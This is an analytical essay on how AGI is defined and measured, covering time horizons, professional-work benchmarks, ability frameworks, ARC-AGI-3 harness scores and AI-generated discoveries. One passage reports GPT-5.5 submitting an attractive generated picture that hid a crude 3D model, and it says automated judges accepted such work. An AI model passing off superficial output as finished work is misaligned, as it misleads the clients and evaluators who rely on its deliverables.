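METR's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a system completes at a stated success rate. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, runs the AI system on the same tasks, and fits a curve of success against human time. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 50%. In METR's figures of January 2026 it rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, to 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. (The minutes are the human's. The system may take far less time.)

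Few employers would keep a worker who failed half the time, so METR also gives an 80% horizon. When it first measured Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, it estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. If the model's risk of failure had been the same for each hour of work, its 80% horizon would have been about a third of its 50% horizon, or an hour and a half. The much shorter estimate suggests that the model also failed some short tasks for reasons that had little to do with their length.

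The longest horizon estimates are the least reliable. In spring 2026 METR reported a horizon of "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, and warned that its current tasks can't support measurements above that. To find the task length at which a system fails half the time, an evaluator needs plenty of tasks that the system fails. When a system completes nearly every task, the estimate depends on a few very long ones and on the shape of the curve fitted to the results. In March 2026 METR corrected its modelling, which lowered the estimates for recent systems by up to 20%.

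### Operating a computer

Brockman particularly emphasized Astra's ability to use a computer as a person does. OSWorld 2.0 tests this, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task. The company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes.

Evaluators can score such tasks by giving partial credit for each part done correctly or by counting only the tasks finished in full. Scores from the two methods can't be compared. A system that completes seven of the ten parts of every task scores 70% with partial credit and zero without it, while a system that finishes 70% of the tasks and doesn't start the rest scores 70% either way. A figure such as 72.6% is therefore hard to interpret unless readers know which method produced it.

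Whether a test should give partial credit depends on the work. A half-cleaned customer database may still be useful, but a half-finished tax return isn't. One legal benchmark on which OpenAI reports results gives zero to any submission with a material factual error, such as an invented citation, and a judge would probably reject it too.

OpenAI reports that Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, another benchmark for agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own). Both scores come from OpenAI, which sells the model. Even if they are accurate, Astra often falls short at computer work, where it should be strongest.

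### Professional tasks and paid projects

Three benchmarks come closer to the procedure above because they use work that professionals do. Brand and Burnham compared them in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (February 2026).

| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks | 1,320, devised by experts in 44 occupations | 480, devised by investment bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers | 240 past projects by freelancers |
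| Average human time | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Judge | experts, who compare AI and human work | an AI system with a marking scheme | experts, who compare AI and human work |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

At the same date, the best systems did 75% of the professional work in one sample as well as people did, and 4% in another.

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) has the widest range, with occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to US output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. One task asks for a price quotation from a maker of medical equipment, another for a private investigator's report on an insurance claim. Experts preferred GPT-5.2 Pro's work to professionals' work in 60% of comparisons and rated it equal in another 14%, for a total of 74%. IBTimes UK reports that GPT-6.2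 Astra beat its predecessor by 6.2 points on GDPval v2, OpenAI's internal follow-up, but that gain can't be added to a score on the original test because the tasks are different.

Brand and Burnham's main criticism is that every task is self-contained. The system gets one prompt with all the information it needs and produces one piece of work. The requirements don't change partway through, and there are no irrelevant files to sort through. They conclude that even a perfect score would mean only that professionals spent more of their time delegating tasks and checking the results, much as programmers now do, and not that AI could do these jobs from end to end.

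The Remote Labor Index is more realistic because its tasks are projects that freelancers had completed for clients on the platform Upwork. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built the index. The projects represent more than 6,000 hours of work, worth over $140,000, in 23 fields, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. One client wanted a 3D model of a pair of earbuds with five animations, and another wanted an arrangement of "Singing in the Rain" for particular instruments. The main result, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which human judges find the AI's work at least as good as the freelancer's.

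*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) reported that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the 10 November ranking with 41.3%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra with 20.8%, as reproduced in Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026). Out of 240 projects, Opus 5.5 is one ahead of Astra, and Fable 5.2 is nearly 50 ahead of both.

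Better test conditions account for some of the rise. In the first round, agents had one hour per project and little relevant software. By July they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised each draft and sent it back, a kind of correction the 20-step calculation leaves out. But Brand and Burnham report that the developers had already extended the time limit and added software when Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 4%, so much of the later improvement probably comes from better models.

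Cost is not the obstacle, since the July runs had a cap of $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models, while the median project had cost its client $200.

The Center for AI Safety also found that time horizons don't work for these projects, because success stayed flat or rose slightly as the human time increased. The models still can't transcribe music, which a skilled musician can do quickly, but they finish some coding and digital art projects in minutes that would take a person hours. Anthropic did find that Claude succeeds less often on longer tasks, but that was in ordinary use, where people choose what to ask it. A 16-hour horizon in software therefore doesn't imply a 16-hour horizon for work in general.

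The center now says that the score is doubling every three months, and that AI may soon do all remote work faster and more cheaply than people. Welingelichte Kringen replies that this is a forecast, and that a percentage can't keep doubling once it has passed 50. A score of 41% on these projects also doesn't mean that AI can do 41% of remote work, because the index includes no conversations with clients and no assignments that run for months.

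### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published in December 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage bet on whether AI will be able to do at least eight of ten hard and very different tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus is a cognitive scientist and a prominent critic of generative AI, and Brundage is a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if AI succeeds, and Brundage will give $20,000 if it doesn't.

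Four of the tasks are things they would expect of ordinary adults: following a new film, including its twists and when to laugh; doing the same for a new novel; writing short biographies and obituaries without inventing anything; and picking up almost any new video game within minutes or hours. Two require expertise: writing persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases, and producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description. The last four are at the limit of what people can do: writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays, making Nobel-calibre discoveries, and translating mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

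A panel of judges will decide whether a system passes. Developers may spend around a million dollars on computing and ten person-weeks adapting a system to each task, but ten entirely separate systems would not count.

A system must do eight of the ten tasks to pass. Three of them require work worthy of a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel, so a system that did only the other seven would fail. Probably no human could do eight. Success would be strong evidence of generality, as Marcus and Brundage say, but failure would be weak evidence against it. The consultancy Forrester similarly argues in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* that several of the tasks describe superintelligence. Forrester's own standard is too low, because the first stage of what it calls AGI need only be effective "within a specific domain under close supervision", which is hard to distinguish from a good narrow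 system.

Astra has no confirmed passes, though on most of the list it is fairer to call it untested than to say it failed. When OpenAI launched it, Marcus wrote that as far as he knew no AI had succeeded on any of the ten tasks (the Physics Forums thread *On Progress Toward AGI* reproduces his comments). He is a party to the bet, and the judges have not ruled. Astra's results are most relevant to two tasks, one on video games and one on mathematics. It did very well on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that resemble small video games, and OpenAI says it helped to formalise the company's proposed Navier–Stokes proof. But the bet requires success on almost any new game, and on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics.

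### How judgments go wrong

A high exam score doesn't show that a system can do the job, though people often read it that way. A bar exam can be short because the examiners take so much about human candidates for granted. Someone who passes it can usually also remember last week's meeting and notice that a client is hiding something, but a language model may pass without being able to do either. Johnson makes the general point about Astra that a high score by itself establishes only strong performance on that benchmark.

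Evaluators also prefer tasks that are easy to score. The Remote Labor Index uses only projects whose results people can judge by looking or listening, so it favours design, video and audio. The Center for AI Safety tried automated scoring, which would be cheaper. Its automated judge matched the human verdicts on older models but accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, whereas people had accepted 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. A judge could discover this only by opening the 3D model, which AI judges and AI workers are bad at for the same reason.

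The three benchmarks mostly leave out tacit and social work. GDPval's occupations include social workers and police supervisors, but it tests the documents they produce, and a social worker's report may be the least important part of a visit to a family. All three also omit the back-and-forth in which a client works out what they want, and the unwritten knowledge of a company's habits that new employees take months to learn.

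These omissions mostly make the systems look more capable than they are, but some errors make them look less capable. Brand and Burnham suspect that APEX-Agents understates what models can do because its harness makes them work with 79 tools, many of which are clumsy versions of software they can already use. APEX-Agents also revised its tasks to make them harder, which may have made them less typical of the job.

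Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, avoids some of these problems by using real tasks from the office of Epoch AI, a research organisation. Epoch AI gave the tasks to six models, including the two in the title, and none met the standard it sets for employees. Epoch AI is only one employer, and a small and unusual one, but whether a model can meet its standard is close to the question Nilsson wanted to ask.

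### The dispute over physical work

None of these benchmarks requires a body. Melanie Mitchell has pointed out that definitions of AGI came to drop physical tasks, and she objects that cognitive and physical work can't be cleanly separated. A plumber tracing a leak reasons about the pipes partly by feeling for damp, and a nurse decides whether to call a doctor partly from a patient's colour and breathing. If the thinking in those jobs counts as cognitive, a system that only reads and writes can't do all cognitive work. Excluding it would leave a good deal of human thought out of the definition. GDPval still had to separate the two kinds of work, and used a language model to classify tasks as physical or digital.

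A definition may limit its scope, for example to non-physical tasks, as long as it does so openly. The distinction between non-physical tasks, such as filing a tax return, and physical ones, such as laying bricks, is useful even though some tasks are hard to classify. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute both restrict their definitions to non-physical work. Marcus and Brundage left physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, out of their bet, partly so that its outcome would not depend on unpredictable advances in hardware.

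That reply works only for someone who keeps to the narrower claim. OpenAI's charter has no such limit, so someone who relies on it can't use the reply. Neither can someone who tests a system on office work and then claims that it can do whatever humans do.

Robots may eventually make the dispute less important. In an announcement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Anthropic says that machines controlled by Fable 5.2 have solved a puzzle cube and unscrewed a bottle cap, and that in a simulation the model outperformed most AI systems built specifically for robots. Cleaning a hotel room is still much harder than these tasks.

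### The verdict on present systems

No present system passes the employment test, because many jobs are manual. Nilsson asked for the fraction of jobs that machines could do, but nobody has measured it.

The charter's definition is easier to meet, but the evidence doesn't show that any system meets it. The best result on paid projects is 41%, from a sample limited to work that a freelancer can do alone at a computer. The best evidence that AI does meet the definition is GDPval, where experts preferred an AI's work to a professional's in 60% of comparisons as early as February. Someone who took "work" to mean well-specified tasks that end in a document could reasonably say that AI already outperforms people at most of it. But people are paid for whole jobs, and Epoch's trial suggests that the leading models still fall short at those. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information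 Age he was confident that an eight-year-old can do some trivial things that Astra can't. He is very likely right, but a system could fail at those things and still meet the charter's definition, which requires only that it outperform people at most work.

AI systems come closer to meeting narrower definitions. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School asks only that an AI match most experts at most intellectual work done on a computer, which he admits leaves out most actual jobs. He finds that Fable 5.2 "almost" meets this standard, and that its gaps have become harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors. That seems a fair reading of the evidence for late 2026, but it may soon be out of date, since the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months.

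## Testing abilities and learning in place of tasks

Some researchers want to test AI for abilities instead of tasks, much as employers do with job applicants. Employers look for abilities such as clear writing or a good memory, rather than testing every task a job involves, and assume that someone who has them will manage most of the work, including work nobody has thought of yet. No list of human tasks can be complete, because people keep inventing new ones, and a score on a sample is a poor guide to tasks unlike those in the sample. If all the tasks depend on a short list of abilities, testing those abilities would avoid the problem. Other researchers would test how efficiently a system learns something new.

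### Ten abilities of a well-educated adult

The most widely discussed list of abilities comes from Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025). *A Definition of AGI* defines AGI as a system whose "cognitive versatility and proficiency" at least match those of a well-educated adult. The definition compares the system with one such adult, not with the combined knowledge of all of them, and leaves out physical skills.

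*A Definition of AGI* uses ten domains based on the broad abilities in Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of results on mental tests. When people who do well on one test also tend to do well on another, a statistical method called factor analysis attributes the overlap to an ability that both tests draw on. The top of the theory's three levels is general intelligence, or *g*, which reflects the tendency of people who are good at one kind of mental test to be good at the rest. Below it are broad abilities such as visual processing, and below those are more than 80 narrow ones. The psychologist Kevin McGrew, who co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, has listed 16 broad abilities besides *g*, including smell and touch, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026).

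Each of the ten domains is worth 10 points, and a system that can do all the tasks in every domain scores 100%, which is the threshold for AGI.

| Domain | Sample task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | Say whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
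| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a few nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address the user mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
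| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out a passage against the clock | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 scored highest in the areas where a system can learn the most from text, and it scored zero on storing new memories. Many of the tasks it failed are easy for people.

Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately specify tasks without fixing a set of questions. Anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available, and developers can't train on a fixed answer key, but two graders may come up with different totals.

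The threshold is also higher than the definition suggests. A score of 100% requires mastering every domain tested, which a college degree doesn't guarantee. The sample questions include an integral and the shape of the sulfur tetrafluoride molecule, and many well-educated lawyers would get both wrong.

No one seems to have published scores for the models of 2026. In August 2026 the website where Hendrycks and colleagues present the framework still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, published in November, also relied on the original scores. The 57% describes a model released in August 2025, so it is well out of date as a measure of AI at the end of 2026.

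### What an average can hide

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that weighting the domains equally is a choice. McGrew's list, for example, treats long-term storage and retrieval as one ability. If the framework did the same and weighted the resulting nine domains equally, GPT-5 would score 61% with no change in its abilities.

Adding the scores into one total is a bigger problem. A system with full marks in nine domains and none in memory storage would score 90%, which sounds close to AGI, but it would forget every customer, instruction and mistake as soon as a conversation ended. Hendrycks and colleagues use almost the same example to warn that their total can mislead, and recommend reporting all ten scores.

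*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes a different average. It uses a family of means with an adjustable exponent *p*:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores, each as a fraction of full marks. At *p* = 1 this is the arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, so a single zero makes the result zero. The system with perfect scores in nine domains gets 90% by the arithmetic mean and 0 by the geometric mean. At *p* = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which weak domains lower even more.

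The proposed measure averages M(p) over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. GPT-5 scores 24% on this measure, compared with an arithmetic mean of 58%, which is one point above the current version's total.

That figure is less reliable than it looks. GPT-5's geometric mean should be 0, but the published value is 16%, which is what one gets by replacing the zero for memory with about one in a million. Small changes near zero also have large effects. If GPT-5 had earned 1% of the marks for memory storage instead of none, its 24% would have risen to about 36%, while the arithmetic mean would have risen by a tenth of a point. The paper points out that 24% is closer than 58% to the scores of about 18% and 10% that two versions of GPT-5 got on ARC-AGI-2, a puzzle benchmark, but one model's results on one benchmark are weak support for a formula.

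The geometric mean has the opposite fault to the arithmetic mean, since it gives the same score to a brilliant system with no memory and to a pocket calculator. The choice of mean doesn't affect whether a system counts as AGI under the framework, because each mean reaches 100% only when all ten scores do. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) also reads the framework this way, and concludes that the systems of 2024 and 2025 fail because the definition requires parity across the whole profile. The choice matters only for estimating how far off AGI is, and the ten separate scores are more useful for that.

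### Google DeepMind's framework

In March 2026, Google DeepMind published its own framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, co-written by Shane Legg. It lists ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition. Evaluators would test a system on secret tasks for each faculty and give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. They would report the percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty. This would supply the human data that Hendrycks and colleagues lack, and it would give each system a profile across the ten faculties instead of placing it in a single row, as the Levels of AGI grid does.

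Under this scheme, a system that falls below the human median on even one faculty has "significant cognitive weaknesses", and by that standard so do most people. If the ten faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. Human abilities tend to be correlated, but even if every pair had a correlation of 0.5, only one person in eleven would be above the median on all ten.

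So far this is a plan for testing, and the paper profiles only hypothetical systems. Existing tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition have large gaps, according to the paper. In its announcement, Google DeepMind invited outsiders to help build new tests through a public competition.

The two frameworks disagree about whether to test a system with its tools. Current models can make up for poor memory by working from a very long record of the conversation or by searching the internet. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create an illusion of generality. The Google DeepMind group would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, though they admit that this is a bit like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. They also note that a history test measures only searching if the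 system can look up the answers. Google DeepMind's approach probably suits a company deciding whether to buy the system, since the company will get the tools too, but there is more reason to use the Hendrycks approach to predict how the system will perform where the tools don't help.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

François Chollet, a computer scientist, thinks that tests of skill don't measure intelligence, because a developer can give a system almost any skill with enough data. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and experience. Suppose two new cashiers can both work the till by lunchtime, but one had already used the same model for years. They are equally skilled, but the one who was new to it learned more that morning. By the same reasoning, a chess program that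 needs millions of games to become a master is a worse learner than a child who becomes one after a few thousand.

Chollet later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests for this kind of learning. Its *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines AGI as the ability to learn whatever humans can learn, just as efficiently. In the foundation's first two benchmarks, the test-taker saw a few pairs of coloured grids and had to infer the rule that turned one into the other. Each puzzle was unique, so memorising answers didn't help. But developers can generate and train on millions of similar puzzles, and the foundation believes that something like this happened, intentionally or not. Google's Gemini 3 received grids of numbers with no mention of ARC or colours, yet its reasoning referred to the numbers by the correct ARC colours.

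ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The player gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. It has up to five keys, an undo button and sometimes the ability to click on a cell, and must find out what they do. To keep prior knowledge roughly equal, the games use only ideas nearly everyone has, such as that objects persist and fall, or that some things pursue goals. They use no words, numbers or learned conventions such as green for "go". The designers also compared the games with one another. Two games were probably too alike if a single program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions.

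The score depends on how many actions a player takes. For each level, the foundation divides a human baseline (roughly the median number of actions among people who completed the level) by the system's count and squares the result. A system that takes 100 actions where the baseline is 10 gets (10/100)², or 1%. Later levels count for more, so a system that matches the baseline on the first three levels of a five-level game and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. If it took twice as many actions as the baseline on those levels, it would score 10%.

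The foundation reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that for each game, at least two of the ten members of the public who tried it finished every level. But OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games, which are easier than the private ones.

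### Astra's two scores

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that less than six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, both on the 55 games that the foundation keeps for testing commercial models.

The lower score comes from the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. It lets a model keep the notes it chooses to write, but not its private reasoning. The higher score comes from the Provider Adapter, which keeps that reasoning between requests and condenses the history when it grows too long. A person playing under the Standard conditions would forget their thinking after each move and have only their notes to go on.

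OpenAI had complained about this in July, when its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol did badly. The harness used at the time discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% by keeping the reasoning and summarising the record.

Memory between moves made more difference to Astra than the amount of reasoning it did. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* observed that Astra scored 96.7% under the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7% at maximum effort under the Standard harness. TNW also corrected its own comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7%.

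ARC Prize rightly treats the two scores as measuring different things. The Standard harness compares models from different companies on equal terms, while the Provider Adapter shows what Astra can do when it runs as its maker intended. The adapter contains no hints about the games. By contrast, the foundation had earlier tried a harness that researchers designed around a few public games, which took Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. The adapter keeps a model's reasoning and summarises its history, which are general features useful for any long task, and human players kept their train of thought too. The 99.9% score is therefore the better measure of Astra's own ability to learn a game.

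Some critics suspect that OpenAI ran the test repeatedly until it got a good score. Live Science reports that a draft announcement gave 98.6% before the published version gave 99.9%. Both figures are in ARC Prize's own results, the first for maximum reasoning effort and the second for high. Reporting the best of six settings makes a model look better, but it made little difference here because the lowest score was 96.7%.

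Astra also learned quickly by the benchmark's measure. At maximum effort under the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected efficiency to keep distinguishing people from machines even after machines could finish the games.

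But the test measures efficiency only by moves in the game, so a model can think for as long as it likes between moves without lowering its score. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, whereas the human testers cost about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they completed.

ARC Prize warned when it launched the benchmark that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, and it repeated this when Astra got one. Unlike most of the real world, the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. The foundation's definition of AGI also covers any skill a human can acquire, of which 55 grid games are a tiny sample. The benchmark is still informative, even though passing it doesn't prove AGI. A system that couldn't learn these games was clearly not AGI by Chollet's definition, and passing removes that reason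 for doubt. In the framework of Hendrycks and colleagues, puzzles like these come under on-the-spot reasoning, where GPT-5 already had seven points out of ten, so a perfect result there would add only three points to its total.

### How much a system has to read first

Joscha Bach objects to how AI systems are trained before they are tested. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system shouldn't need to take in the whole internet, or use vast amounts of computing power on the simplest query. He would expect such a system to be more compact than a human and to have read less.

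Astra's results don't settle whether it is an efficient learner under Chollet's definition. It learned each game in fewer moves than people did, but only after training on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. The answer depends on whether that training counts as experience or as prior knowledge. If it is experience, Astra has had an enormous amount of practice, and its quick success with the games is much less impressive. If it is prior knowledge, one can compare it with what evolution built into the human brain over hundreds of millions of years, which nobody counts against a child. To avoid this issue, ARC-AGI-3 uses games that are as unlike the training data as its designers can make them, but it can't show how much of Astra's skill at unfamiliar games comes from having read about so many familiar ones.

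Bach's description is too demanding as a standard for AGI because it requires a system to be more compact than a human, which would make it better than us. The weaker claim, that a system with human-level intelligence should need no more data than a person, is easier to defend, but whether it matters depends on the system's purpose. A system that needed more data than a person to learn the work, but can now do it, still qualifies under the any-task definition. Needing more data matters more when there is little to learn from, as with a rare disease or the unwritten habits of a small firm.

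### Whether human tests measure the same thing in machines

Psychologists ask people to repeat strings of digits because those who can repeat long strings tend to be good at other mental work too. A tape recorder can repeat far longer strings, but that isn't a sign of broader mental ability.

*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) examines this problem for Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory. Using the theory only to list abilities worth testing requires little justification. Treating a score as a measurement of a machine's ability requires separate evidence, and so does using the score to predict how the machine will do at something else. Evidence from people doesn't automatically apply to machines, and evidence from one family of models doesn't automatically apply to another.

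In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found that scores on 12 tests were correlated across 591 language models, much as they are in people. But Hendrycks and colleagues note that the capabilities of AI systems also rise with the computing power used to train them. A model with a bigger training budget may do better at everything for that reason alone, in which case the common factor would reflect spending on training. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) calls it surprising that people arguing over AGI have largely ignored psychologists' existing definition of general intelligence. That definition would not have settled the argument, because *g* summarises how people differ from one another. It can rank the members of a group, but it sets no level at which an individual becomes "general".

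The same test can also be a different task for a machine than for a person. In ARC-AGI-3, people see a coloured picture, while models receive each frame as text. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that success on the benchmark depends on perception, not planning. The foundation had ruled out perception as the obstacle because Opus 4.6 could nearly master one game in the same text format when given a special harness. That evidence is weak, because the harness did not help with another game.

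Tests of ability are useful only if they predict how a system will do at tasks nobody has tested. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* acknowledges that researchers have yet to establish the link between its ten faculties and real work, and it recommends also testing systems on the actual job. Astra's results support that advice. It beat the human baseline at learning unfamiliar games, but it did acceptable work on only 20.8% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

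## Testing whether a system generates scientific knowledge

Under the science definition, a system has to discover something that nobody knows, so an evaluator can't mark it against a list of answers. Astra's learning of the games in ARC-AGI-3 doesn't meet this standard, because the designers already knew the rules of every game. The definition doesn't need a long list of human tasks, but its supporters disagree about which findings count.

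### Explanations, relativity and the artificial scientist

The physicist David Deutsch (2019) has the strictest version of this test. He reserves the word "thinking" for processes that can create understanding, or explanatory knowledge, and writes that this is the property to look for in AGI. A prediction can be right without an explanation. Babylonian astronomers, for example, predicted lunar eclipses from records of earlier ones without knowing that the Earth's shadow caused them.

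Deutsch, following the philosopher Karl Popper, thinks scientists start with a problem, guess at explanations, then criticise and test the guesses, rather than extracting theories from data. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* quotes him saying this in reply to a test for AGI that Altman had proposed. Deutsch doesn't think anyone can test for AGI the way they test a piece of software. He says we know that people are general intelligences from their stories, and above all from the motivations they choose. *AGI and The Beginning of Infinity*, by onepercentrule, reports another of his reasons, that an observer can't tell how much of the knowledge in a program's output was already in its input. This is a serious difficulty with language models, which were trained on a large part of everything people have written. In a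 talk recorded as Deutsch and Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, Deutsch concludes that progress in AI is not progress in AGI.

He probably goes too far in ruling out tests. We learn other people's stories by watching and listening to them, and we could learn a machine's the same way. Evaluators can also control what goes into a program.

Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, proposed such a test in February 2026. According to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. "If that is possible, that would be AGI," he said. He has also asked whether a system that plays Go at world-champion level could have invented Go. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, he says AI still lacks the ability to come up with hypotheses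 and not just prove existing ones.

The Einstein test is hard to run fairly. By 1911 Einstein had already published the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects, so the training data would contain the start of his discovery. The evaluator would also reveal which problem to work on by asking for a new theory of gravity. And a system might fail only because too little text survives from before 1911 to train a good model.

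Bennett (2025), in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, treats intelligence as adaptation and AGI as an artificial scientist. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes the job in more detail. Such a system draws on existing knowledge, forms hypotheses, designs experiments, runs them physically or on a computer, interprets the results and revises its theories, with a stated degree of autonomy. This version is the easiest to test because an evaluator can watch each step. It is also more lenient than Deutsch's, because a system could do part of the job by finding that an old heart drug slows a cancer, without explaining why.

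### Five checks on a claimed discovery

An evaluator who hears that a machine has discovered something can ask five questions.

1. Is it correct? If the proof is in Lean, a computer can check every step. SiliconANGLE (2026) notes that a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement says what the open problem asks. In biology, someone has to do experiments.
2. Is it new? In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had in fact found solutions in papers that people had already published.
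3. Does it matter? The product of two 40-digit numbers that nobody has ever multiplied is correct and new, but worthless.
4. Who chose the question and the method? A system that only carries out someone else's plan is more like an instrument than a scientist.
5. Does it explain anything, or only predict? Even a proof can be correct without helping anyone see why the theorem is true.

Strictly speaking, a result only has to be correct and new to count as new knowledge. Hassabis's test also requires it to be important. Deutsch cares most about whether the system chose its own problem and whether it explained anything.

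A discovery could pass all five checks and still reveal little about how often the system makes discoveries. As the mathematician Terence Tao said of AI in a 2026 lecture, "Successes are announced and failures are not." The main results of 2026 came from several systems, so it also matters which system produced each result.

| Result | System | What people supplied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Solutions to 2 of 68 Erdős problems | a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra | the problems, already stated in Lean |
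| Proof for the Navier–Stokes problem | an unreleased OpenAI model | the problem, and easier ones to start on |
| An enzyme system in viruses | about 950 Claude agents | the type of enzyme to look for, and all the laboratory work |
| Two AI research papers, both rejected | Claude Opus 4.8 | the research questions |

### Open problems on a fixed budget

Erdős, who died in 1996, posed many hundreds of problems. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester catalogues them on a website, which listed 652 as unsolved in August 2026. Some of the problems AI had solved by then were obscure and needed only standard techniques. So Epoch AI asked Bloom to choose the most interesting and difficult problems for its benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős. He picked 68, and included a problem only if a human who solved it would deserve a paper in a high-level journal.

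Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports a test in which each model got one attempt at each of 68 problems, with $300 of computing, 72 hours, no internet access and no human help. The model had to produce a proof or disproof in Lean. Astra solved two of the problems, at a cost of $218 and $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none.

Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and varying set-ups, and it solved three more problems, which don't count towards its score. Each successful attempt cost between $47 and $1,384, but all the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five problems solved. Astra solved one problem in all six attempts and another in all four, so its success on those two wasn't luck. It failed at least once on each of the other three.

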